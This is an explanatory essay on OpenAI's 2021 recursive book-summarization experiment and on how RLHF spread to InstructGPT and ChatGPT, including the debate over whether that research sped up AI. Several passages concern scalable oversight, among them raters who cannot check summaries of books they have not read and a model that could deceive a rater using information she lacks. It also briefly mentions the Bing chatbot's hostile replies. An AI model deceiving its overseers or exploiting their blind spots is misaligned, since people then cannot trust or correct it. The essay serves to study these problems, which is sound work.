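A rater can reject "pls halp" without reading the original post, but a summary that names the wrong murderer would be much harder to catch. The 2020 study did little to address that problem because its posts were short enough for raters and researchers to read in full. Stiennon and colleagues say that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because people only have to read the article.

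The raters wrote their naive interpretations before seeing the post, but chose between the summaries only after reading it. If they had also chosen beforehand, the researchers could have directly measured what raters get wrong without the source by counting how often reading it changed their choice.

The quality control would also be hard to repeat on books. If each comparison required ten hours of reading a novel, 65,000 comparisons would take 650,000 hours, or more than 300 years of full-time work. Raters could cut that total a lot by judging many pairs of summaries for each book they read, but the researchers would still have to read the books to check the raters' judgments.

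The over-optimization experiment also relied on short posts. Gao and colleagues distinguish between a reward model that fails to match people's labels and labels that fail to match what people want. Stiennon and colleagues could see the first kind of failure because their raters had read the posts and voted for the summaries less often as they got worse. If the raters had been unable to check the source, their votes might not have revealed the decline.

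Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. They suggested, as one approach, training AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately, and cited the 2018 amplification paper.

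## The 2021 book experiment and its tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues tried this kind of help on novels in 2021. Their training books came from the data GPT-3 had learned from, were mostly fiction, and averaged more than 100,000 words. A rater would have needed many hours to read one, and the GPT-3-family models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about four pages, at a time. The researchers dealt with both limits by splitting the work into tasks small enough for a rater or a model to do in one go.

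### Cutting up a book

A program splits the book by a fixed rule. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, the program cuts it into chunks of similar length, applies the same rule to each chunk in turn, joins the chunk summaries and has the model summarize the result.

This produces a tree of tasks. The leaf tasks are at the bottom, which Wu and colleagues call height 0. In each, the model reads about 600 tokens of the book and writes a summary of at most 128 tokens. At height 1, the program joins 10 to 13 of those summaries, and the model condenses them into at most 192 tokens. Higher up, the program joins up to eight summaries, or as few as two if there isn't much text left, and the limit rises to 384 tokens. Each step should make the text 5 to 10 times shorter, though the last step often shrinks it less.

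An average book has about 200 leaf tasks and 20 tasks at height 1. The 20 summaries from height 1 are split into groups of up to eight, which gives three tasks at height 2. A single task at height 3 then combines the three resulting summaries into a summary of the book. The total is about 224 tasks, nine tenths of them leaves. Only a few books need a fourth level of joining.

The program is designed to cut at chapter breaks and other gaps in the text, but it doesn't always do so. It also uses a random seed, so the researchers could cut the same book in slightly different places. Changing only the seed changed the final summaries a lot.

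A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow on its own, so the program also gives the model its earlier summaries from the same depth, meaning the same number of steps below the top of the tree. To summarize pages 5 and 6, for example, the model reads those two pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4. If the earlier summaries don't all fit, the program drops the oldest first.

At the leaves, a 600-token passage and a 128-token summary leave about 1,320 tokens, enough for the previous ten summaries even if they are all at the maximum length. At height 1, thirteen full-length summaries take up 1,664 tokens and the new summary needs up to 192, which leaves room for just one earlier summary. Most summaries were shorter than the limit, so in practice more would fit. The researchers also tried supplying the earlier pages instead of summaries, but this worked less well because the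 models couldn't fit enough of them in their input.

This context only covers what came before. When the model summarizes chapter 2, it has no information about chapter 30.

The model's input is the earlier summaries, a separator, the text to summarize and the phrase "TL;DR:", after which the model writes its summary. Every task in the tree has this form, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better.

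### *Romeo and Juliet* as a tree

OpenAI put some of its summary trees for public-domain works online. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts the demo page showed for *Romeo and Juliet*, and Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* gives the same counts for the first step. The averages and ratios below are calculated from these counts.

| Text | Pieces | Total words | Average words per piece | Times shorter than the row above |
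|---|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 | 25,433 | 353 | |
| Leaf summaries (height 0) | 72 | 5,809 | 81 | 4.4 |
| Summaries of summaries (height 1) | 7 | 692 | 99 | 8.4 |
| Final summary (height 2) | 1 | 116 | 116 | 6.0 |

The final summary is about 219 times shorter than the play. Because the play is short, its tree ends at height 2. Each task at height 1 joins about ten leaf summaries, or 830 words. Anyone checking the final summary against its input has to read 692 words, less than 3% of the play.

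The tree also shows how the model arrived at the summary. A reader who doubts a plot point can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage, which OpenAI lists as one of the method's advantages. Dynamically Typed points out that a reader can also see what the model left out at each step.

### Training on one task at a time

The training follows the recipe of Stiennon and colleagues, with tasks from the trees in place of Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues hired many of the same raters, and often had a second rater comment in detail on the first one's work. They repeated four steps:

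1. They run their best models over a set of books, so that every task in the trees has an input. People could have written the lower-level summaries, but that would have cost far too much.
2. They pick a task from one of the trees.
3. They give its input to a rater, who either writes a summary herself (a demonstration) or compares summaries that the current model wrote. She usually gets three summaries and compares all three pairs, so that she has to read the input only once.
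4. They train on the results, using demonstrations for behavioral cloning and comparisons for the reward model and reinforcement learning.

The policy's reward is again the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02 in most runs. Each run lasted up to 200,000 episodes.

Each task is its own episode, so this reward doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Suppose a leaf summary leaves out a torn glove that identifies the murderer 300 pages later. The leaf summary's reward stays the same, however bad the final summary is as a result. The researchers trained this way because their raters had also judged one task at a time. This avoids the problem of working out which of 224 summaries spoiled the last one, but the policy never learns which details in a passage matter later.

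Every round of reinforcement learning started from the latest behaviorally cloned model, even when an earlier round had produced a better model. Reinforcement learning tended to make a model's writing less varied, and at one point the policy strongly favored summaries that began "[X] reflects". Restarting from the cloned model kept such patterns from carrying over into the next round.

### Starting with the opening pages

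Tasks above the leaves take only model-written text as input. Training the model changes the summaries it writes, which changes the inputs of later tasks.

Suppose a new model is trained on raters' comparisons of height-1 summaries whose inputs came from an earlier model. When the new model summarizes a book, it has to combine leaf summaries that it wrote itself. These may be better than the earlier model's, or they may have a new quirk, such as all beginning with "reflects", but either way they are unlike the inputs it trained on. This is called auto-induced distributional shift. It gets worse toward the end of a book, where more of the earlier summaries come from the new model, and especially toward the top of the tree, where the text has passed through the model several times.

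Wu and colleagues didn't measure how large the effect was. They did find that more training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. To avoid spending raters' time on tasks whose inputs were still poor, they trained in three stages:

- **First leaves.** The model trains only on the 10 to 13 leaf tasks that feed the first height-1 task, which cover roughly the first 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of a book. It does them in order, and its summaries become the context for the next ones.
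- **First subtree.** The researchers add the height-1 task that joins those summaries.
- **Full tree.** Tasks can come from anywhere in the book. The program picks a depth at random, then a task at that depth. The policy first does the tasks just below it, then combines the summaries it has written. For anything further down, the program uses trees that the researchers prepared before the run.

Picking the depth first gives the few tasks near the top much more weight than they have in a real tree. Only about a third of the reinforcement-learning tasks in the last stage were leaves.

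The researchers moved to the next stage whenever the summaries looked "good enough" and admit that they chose the timing ad hoc. By the end of the second stage, the model could summarize whole books, although it had trained only on their openings. It could do this because joining ten summaries from the end of a novel is much the same task as joining ten from the beginning.

Raters usually worked through the first leaves of a book in a single sitting, so by the fourth passage a rater had read the previous three, while the model had only its summaries of them. Wu and colleagues didn't expect this to affect the results, but later listed this arrangement among their mistakes because it complicated the software and gave people and models slightly different tasks.

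### Judging a summary by its input

Raters judged coverage, accuracy and coherence, as in 2020. Higher in the tree, they also judged abstraction, meaning whether a summary described larger arcs and themes where possible instead of listing events. Each summary had to follow on from the earlier ones and make clear who its pronouns referred to. Writers could mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]".

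The instructions also dealt with the preference for long summaries that had complicated the 2020 results. A rater comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one had to decide which was better for its length. Wu and colleagues report that under these instructions, length had no significant effect on quality ratings.

Raters judged each summary's accuracy and coverage only against the task's direct input. For a leaf task, that input was a passage of the book. For every task above the leaves, it was a set of model-written summaries, which the rater had to treat as true.

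Praxis quotes a lower-level summary of the balcony scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. Juliet asks Romeo if he is Romeo and a Montague, and "Romeo says that he is neither." In the play, he offers to be neither if she dislikes either name. A rater with the passage could mark the summary down for omitting this condition, but a rater one level up would see only the denial. Strictly speaking, she would have to penalize a higher-level summary that explained what Romeo meant, because nothing in its input supports the explanation.

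The rule makes each judgment quick. It is also sound in principle for accuracy, because if every summary in a tree is faithful to its input, the final summary is faithful to the book. But small error rates compound over the four rounds of summarizing that an average book goes through. If each round kept 95% of claims correct and never repaired an earlier error, about 81% of the claims in the final summary would be correct.

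The rule can fail for coverage even if every rater does her job perfectly. The rater who saw the passage with the torn glove had no reason to think it was important. The rater at height 1 never learned about the glove, so she couldn't object that the summary left it out.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred a rater or model to summarize the whole stretch of the book that the input stands for, or to judge a summary of that stretch. The rater or model would use the lower-level summaries as an aid and could go back to the original text when needed, for example when the summaries were confusing or contradicted one another. At the top of the tree, the reward model would then predict how well a summary represents the book. The researchers thought this would be especially useful if the model could also answer questions about the text.

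The main obstacle was the models' short context. If a rater looks up twenty pages before choosing a summary, a reward model limited to four has to predict that choice without most of the text the rater used. The change would also have complicated the software and made the raters' work harder, so the researchers deferred it and started with the simpler version.

Models with longer contexts have removed part of that obstacle. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model chunk summaries to merge, along with supporting context for proofreading and resolving conflicts. This helps with writing the summary, but Wu and colleagues wanted the person judging it to have the original text as well.

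### What it took from the 2018 proposals

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification. A person who writes a height-1 summary from a dozen leaf summaries is working with a dozen copies of the current model, and the next model learns from that summary. The method is also a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries count as help in evaluating the higher ones.

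In amplification as Christiano and colleagues proposed it, however, the person chooses the subquestions. Someone puzzled by a chapter summary could ask who Tom is or look at the relevant part of the text. In the book experiment, the program always assigns the same task, summarizing a chunk of text, and it divides the book into chunks without regard to the plot.

Wu and colleagues also sketch a general procedure in which a model decides at each step whether to answer or to ask for help with another subtask. It requests one subtask at a time, so that a later question can depend on an earlier answer. Their example is a report on climate change interventions, where one subtask is to find out how effective reducing food waste would be. For books, they only needed to train the model to answer, because the program handled the splitting. They say it remains an open question how many real tasks can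 be split up this way.

Fixed splitting is still in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) splits books that exceed a model's context into chunks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. *DTCRS* (2026) also starts by cutting the document into 500-token chunks, but it makes the upper part of the tree more flexible. It uses the document's table of contents to break a reader's question into smaller ones and groups the text around those.

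The order of training also differs. Amplification trains the model on questions of every difficulty from the start, when its answers are still useless. Wu and colleagues started with the leaves of the tree and moved up only once the lower summaries were passable.

Amplification also trains a model to answer the whole question by itself, so the decomposition can be discarded after training, while the book model has to build its tree for every book. Training a single model to go straight from book to summary would have required a much longer context. It also wouldn't have saved much computation, because most of the computation goes into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree.

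The book experiment differs most from recursive reward modeling in what the helpers do. In the 2018 example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels, the assistants report on a book that another system wrote. In the book experiment, the lower-level summaries help the rater, but they are also the text that the policy has to summarize. Above the leaves, the policy therefore has no more information about the book than the rater does, apart from whatever it retains from GPT-3's training data. It has little chance to deceive her using information she lacks, and an error in a lower summary misleads them both. This makes the rater's job easier than in the situation the 2018 proposals were meant for, where the system may have far more information than the person judging it.

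## What the book experiment found, and what its raters could not see

To find out how many such errors reached the final summaries, Wu and colleagues needed judges who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads. These books were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Thirty-four were fiction, and the other six included Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*.

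Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary of it. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The researchers trained models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, each in three ways. One version learned only by behavioral cloning, on tasks from the whole tree. A second went on to reinforcement learning on the whole tree, and a third had reinforcement learning only on the first subtree, at the opening of each book. Each model summarized every book three times, with the text cut in different places.

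### Scores from people who had read the books

More than 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary. More than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the raters' own.

The paper's abstract gives the first figure as about 5% of books, but the results section gives it as over 5% of summaries. With 40 books and three summaries of each, 5% of the books is two, while 5% of the summaries is six, which could come from anywhere between two and six books.

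When two raters had read the same book, they agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. Agreement on summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 was 72%, but the book summaries were probably easier to rank because they varied so much. One summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who survives a plane crash, came from a model trained by behavioral cloning. It repeats over and over that the boy is famous because he survived, and it scored 1. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than the cloned ones at the larger size, and the gap was narrower at the smaller size.

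### What the reading cost

Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. With two raters for each of 40 books, that comes to more than 1,040 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, before scoring began.

The training tasks took minutes. For a leaf task, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. With the reading time spread over three comparisons, the estimate is 2.3 minutes per comparison, and the measured time was 1.8 minutes. Throughout the tree, writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

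The researchers collected about 100,000 of these labels. They estimate that raters could have read and summarized at most 2,000 different books in the same time. At 13 hours per book, 2,000 books would take 26,000 hours, enough for about 100,000 tasks of 15 minutes each. Many of the labels were quicker comparisons, so raters could probably have covered well under 2,000 books.

Asking each reader for several summaries of the same book would have spread the reading time over more summaries, but raters found it hard to write summaries that differed substantially. The researchers never trained a model on whole-book summaries for comparison. They thought this would probably be infeasible, partly because the model would have to identify which parts of a very long text each summary drew on. Their results therefore show that supervising small tasks takes little human time and works to some extent,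 but not how it compares with spending the same hours on whole books.

### Training without the book, testing with it

The paper's abstract says that raters could "supervise and evaluate the models quickly" without reading entire books. This is true of the training, but the evidence that the training partly worked comes from 80 readings of entire books, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

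Wu and colleagues don't report an experiment in which one group scores a final summary after reading the book and another scores the same summary using only the lower-level summaries. This would have directly measured how much raters miss without the book, and it would have cost little extra because they had already paid raters to read the books and score the summaries.

Some of the paper's indirect evidence is encouraging, because in two cases judging the parts was enough to pick the better system. Before the final test, raters had scored the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree lower than the previous one on individual tasks, and the people who read the books reached the same conclusion. For the smaller cloned model, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words worked best at the same value on leaf tasks and on whole books.

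Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any of the individual tasks. Someone who saw only the task scores would have picked the better model but greatly overestimated how good it was.

### Why good parts made a poor whole

Omissions compound from round to round, just as inaccuracies do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four rounds keeps 85% of what matters in its input. A rater at any level would see a summary that is 85% complete, which looks pretty good, but someone who has read the book would find that the final summary keeps only 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of what matters.

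Real errors are less regular than this. Many disappear when a later summary leaves out the sentence that contains them, while others take up a larger share of the text at each step. In the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that OpenAI put online, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play, he believes she is already dead and buys it for himself. He tells the poison to come with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which a model that saw only this speech could easily misread. The mistake remained in the 116-word summary even though the play was in GPT-3's training data.

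Another error came from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". This mistake matters a lot in a novel about who marries whom. A rater with only the same passage would have had no better way to tell what he meant.

More careful raters wouldn't fix this kind of error, because the information they need is elsewhere in the book. The same is true of details like the torn glove, which become important only later. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds through small hints spread over many chapters. Each hint is too minor to belong in a chapter summary, so every rater is right to accept a summary without it, and the final summary misses one of the book's main themes. The researchers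 thought a model that learned how to split up the work might avoid some of their problems, but perhaps not this one.

### Five summaries and their scores

The paper prints five summaries by models trained with reinforcement learning, one for each overall score from 2 to 6. The researchers picked each book at random from those with a summary at the required score, so the five show the range of quality, not how common each score was. The last column gives the overall score of the best human-written summary of the same book.

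| Book | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Best human summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

In four of the five examples, the overall score equals the score for coverage. The score for coherence, the one quality a rater can judge without the book, is never lower than the overall score and is sometimes higher. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect these scores if summaries tend to look better to people who haven't read the source.

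The narrator of *In an Instant* is Finn, a girl who dies in a car crash and, as a ghost, watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. The model's summary leaves Finn out. In it, Mo dies in the crash but later attends a wedding, where she notices that her mother is standing alone. A rater without the book might suspect a mistake, or might guess that Mo is a ghost, which is close to the real plot but wrong about who the ghost is.

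Even the summary that scored 6 seems to contain a mistake of this kind. In it, Edward gets a letter from a man called Mark, who has left him $7.3 million. According to the human-written summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane that crashed, and the money reaches Edward through Mark's brother. A reader new to the book would find no reason in the model's summary to doubt the letter.

Wu and colleagues listed the problems their raters reported roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confused characters came first. The models attributed actions to the wrong characters, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author. Long dialogues and unclear pronouns made this worse, and joining summaries together probably did too. Such errors are still common enough that *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of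 novels, includes swapped roles and invented family ties among its error types.

The next problem on the list was that the models failed to pick out what mattered. One summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama became president. The models also gave too much space to the early part of a book and had trouble with flashbacks. Their summaries often read like lists of events. The summary of *Big Summer*, a murder mystery, correctly named the suspected killer but stopped while the suspect was pointing a gun, before the heroine overpowered her.

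### Letting the model look back at the book

Wu and colleagues put off the idea of consulting the original text. Four years later, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried a version of it in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using Llama 3.1, a family of openly available models. They used prompts alone, with no training on human feedback. In their most successful version, when the model merged lower-level summaries, it also read key sentences that a separate program had copied from each part of the book.

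They tested this on 194 recent books, using an automatic score that checks a summary's individual facts against an expert-written summary. With the larger Llama model, the score rose from 42.2 to 45.6 when the copied sentences supported the lower-level summaries, but fell to 23.5 when they replaced them. They found that the final summaries then tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, so the model apparently needed the lower-level summaries to keep track of the main events.

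Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one romance novel by hand. When merging used the supporting sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging. The percentages for ordinary merging fit a summary with 22 claims, in which case the improvement would be about three claims. They checked only one book because hiring several people to read and understand more would have been too expensive, the same obstacle the 2021 experiment was trying to get around.

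### Facts from other books

The 2021 models sometimes added things that weren't in the text. One summary referred to Leia as Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which is true in *Star Wars* but wasn't in the passage. When Wu and colleagues gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, including Voldemort, it still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort".

The experiment used books from 2020 to rule out this kind of help, but that didn't entirely work. The model's summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, included characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. A rater who had read the book noticed the error, but one who knew only the trilogy might have taken the familiar names as a sign that the summary was accurate.

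Prior knowledge may also have helped with nonfiction. The six nonfiction books all ranked in the top eleven by average summary score, and four were in the top five. The researchers think fiction is harder to summarize because of problems such as mixing up characters. But GPT-3 would also have known a good deal about Obama's presidency without reading his memoir, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

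### Labels at the bottom of the tree and at the top

In 2020, the group could not say whether raters' comparisons were more useful than summaries written by the same people. The book experiment answered this for leaf tasks. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. But a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and comparisons took about a third as long to collect as summaries. Once a model writes reasonably well, comparing its summaries therefore seems a better use of a rater's time than writing new ones, at least when the rater can read the whole passage.

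The reward model did worse on leaf tasks than it had on Reddit posts, and Wu and colleagues later thought they should have started with shorter passages. They also had raters highlight the exact words in a summary that were wrong or unclear, much as the 2019 team had suggested. Training the reward model on these highlights first didn't improve it, but the researchers had explored the idea only briefly and were still excited about it.

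Labels from higher up the tree brought no measurable benefit. The model trained by reinforcement learning on only the opening of each book summarized whole books about as well as the best model trained on the full tree. Further training on the full tree made the largest model noticeably worse.

The researchers offered several possible reasons:

- They had done little tuning of the largest models, because each run cost so much computing power.
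- Full-tree reinforcement learning may have given leaf tasks too little weight. The best full-tree model did better than the first-subtree model on higher tasks and worse on lower ones, which may have cancelled out.
- Raters agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. Since the inputs get worse toward the top of the tree, the labels there were probably noisier.

None of these fully explains why more data made the model worse. The last model scored lower at every level, so it hadn't improved on higher-level tasks at the expense of leaf tasks. The cloned model and the reward model behind it hadn't become much worse on lower-level tasks either. Wu and colleagues say they have no good hypothesis and can't rule out a bug or bad luck in a single run.

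In the higher tasks, raters rely on a model's work to judge a stretch of text they haven't read, and the 2018 proposals were meant to help people do that. Most of the measured success can be explained without that help. People supervised short tasks, mostly ones whose source they could read in full, and the model applied what it had learned to the rest of the book. That result is useful and took little of the raters' time, but it is weaker evidence that model-written summaries help people supervise what they can't check.

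The drop in agreement is also a limited warning sign, because it appears when the input is confusing. Two raters who both have to treat a clear but false input as true can agree perfectly.

### Two benchmarks, and a model that knew the answers

Wu and colleagues also tested their models on two public benchmarks. One of them, BookSum, compares summaries of whole books with human-written references, using ROUGE and a related score that allows for differences in wording. On single-word ROUGE, the first-subtree model scored 43.2, ahead of 39.5 for the best earlier system. Because the final summaries were much shorter than the references, the researchers submitted the joined summaries from one level below the top, so the scores don't cover the last round of summarizing. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the books were in GPT-3's training data, though the summary trees they inspected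 seemed to be based on the text rather than the model's memory.

The researchers tested their summaries on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, by giving them to a separate question-answering model in place of the full text. The best result was 21.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer, compared with 32.0 for the strongest earlier system. OpenAI amended its original claim about this benchmark after learning that earlier work had scored higher.

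When the researchers used GPT-3 as the question-answering model without giving it a summary, it beat every published result on three of the four measures and nearly matched the best on the fourth. The questions came from Wikipedia plot summaries of existing works, and GPT-3 had apparently learned enough about those works in training to answer well. A benchmark of well-known books is therefore a very weak test of summary quality when such a model answers the questions.

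A small trial on the same questions gives a better idea of how much the summaries left out. The researchers looked at 100 questions and judged that the final summaries contained a correct answer to only 10, and part of an answer, or enough to infer one, for another 12. They then ran the tree again with the question added to every task, so that the model could keep relevant details in each summary. This time they found 29 correct answers and 8 partial ones, even though a substantial share of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied. This required summarizing the whole book again for each question. It also required telling the model from the first page what would matter later in the book, which neither the model nor the rater had known during training.

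## 2022 onward: how the method spread to chatbots, and the dispute over that

After the 2020 study, some members of the summarization team worked on the novels, while others, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, adapted the method for the language models OpenAI was selling. Paul Christiano, who ran the team until he left at the start of 2021, described the split in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the usual name for training a policy against a reward model learned from raters' choices.

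The commercial branch produced InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues write that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for some 33,000. The researchers then trained a reward model and a policy as before. The main change was in the prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The customers asked for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions, and only 4.2% of the requests were for summaries.

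InstructGPT didn't need a tree of tasks. A rater can read and compare two short stories about a bear at the beach in a minute, with no source to check. The researchers also generally told raters to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. So the half of the research that went into products assumes that raters have enough time and skill to judge the output.

### What human feedback was worth

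The table shows how often raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

| Compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

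Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large and costs far more to run. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with summaries in 2020, when it called human feedback "more cost-effective than simply scaling up" for specific tasks. With InstructGPT, the effect held for most of what customers asked for.

The method also took little computing compared with training a model from scratch. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60, less than 2% of that. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They meant this as good news for alignment research, but companies selling language models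 could also see it as a commercial reason to use the method.

The comparison with imitation matters most for the later dispute, because imitation was the obvious alternative. But the raters ranked outputs for more than twice as many prompts as they wrote answers for, so the two methods did not get equal effort. As in 2020, nobody tested how far additional written answers would have narrowed the gap.

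### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, ChatGPT drew on techniques from InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the internet. Some safety researchers had joined the WebGPT project, including Jeff Wu from the summarization team. One argument for treating WebGPT as alignment work was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. The browsing was unreliable, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

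UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. DeepMind and Anthropic had also built assistants with human feedback. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, led the work on DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had expected it to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". *Decoding Alignment* (2025) described RLHF and similar techniques as the de facto cornerstone of alignment training after a model's initial training on text.

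### How much did it speed things up?

Christiano's retrospective came out eight weeks after ChatGPT. In it, he defended the research against several charges. The most serious was that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He replied that imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed "wildly" that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

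Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* appeared, disagreed in the replies. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that.

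They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building general AI and that the release might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened without the release, and no data can settle which is closer. They also estimate the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was one part of it.

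It is easier to test whether imitation would have worked nearly as well. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. The models may have differed in other ways, though, so the comparison shows at most that reinforcement learning added little. Because both models relied on people's ratings, it can't show what a chatbot would have been like without human feedback.

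Ngo cites the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT as evidence against Christiano, but he says the larger model it beat was one OpenAI had fine-tuned on written examples. Ouyang and colleagues say it was plain GPT-3. The 73% win over the imitation model in the table supports Ngo's point better, although it doesn't show whether the public would have noticed the difference.

Another piece of evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. Habryka took it to show what happens when a company tries to manage without RLHF, but he was relying on another writer's guesses about how Microsoft had trained it. A commenter objected that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, which suggests the training was poor. In 2026, Ngo repeated the claim about Sydney as though it were established.

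Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's success to other factors: it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, and few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The timing partly fits this explanation, since developers had been using InstructGPT models for months without anything like the same excitement. But that only shows that a good model wasn't enough. An easy chat window probably wouldn't have been enough either if the model had answered questions with lists of similar questions, as GPT-3 sometimes did.

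### Would someone else have done it?

By 2019, groups outside OpenAI had already used human feedback to train models for dialogue, translation and summarization. Christiano also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have reached RLHF or something as good anyway. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

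Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if colleagues had argued forcefully that the work was dangerous. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no ties to Christiano's circle, and he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Ngo made the same complaint about DeepMind, which needed Irving's arrival to start a serious language-model effort. He thought the people who might have done the work anyway were mostly other alignment researchers, each excusing their own work by saying someone else would do it.

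This is a good objection to the excuse, but it leaves open how long the delay would have been. If every safety researcher had refused, companies would still have had large language models that didn't follow instructions well, and a strong incentive to fix them. Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus for not publicizing chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, more than a year before it became common. It became common anyway, so holding back may delay a useful technique without preventing it, though one example is weak evidence about how long RLHF would have taken.

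Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is reasonable, but if getting RLHF a year or two early really helped safety research, companies also had it that much earlier for their products.

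He also argued that some early acceleration is good. If companies had put off making their models useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. Ngo thinks this kind of argument can justify speeding up almost anything, because there is always some other bottleneck that will supposedly slow things down later. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The industry doesn't seem to have used up its easy gains early, but nobody can say how steep the rise would have been without ChatGPT.

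Ngo says he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. He objects mainly to the judgment of the researchers, who set out to make AI safer but ended up accelerating it and mostly didn't revise their reasoning in public. Irving has come close to conceding part of this. Explaining his move to the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI progress. He still thought the arguments for such work were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

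### Groundwork for what?

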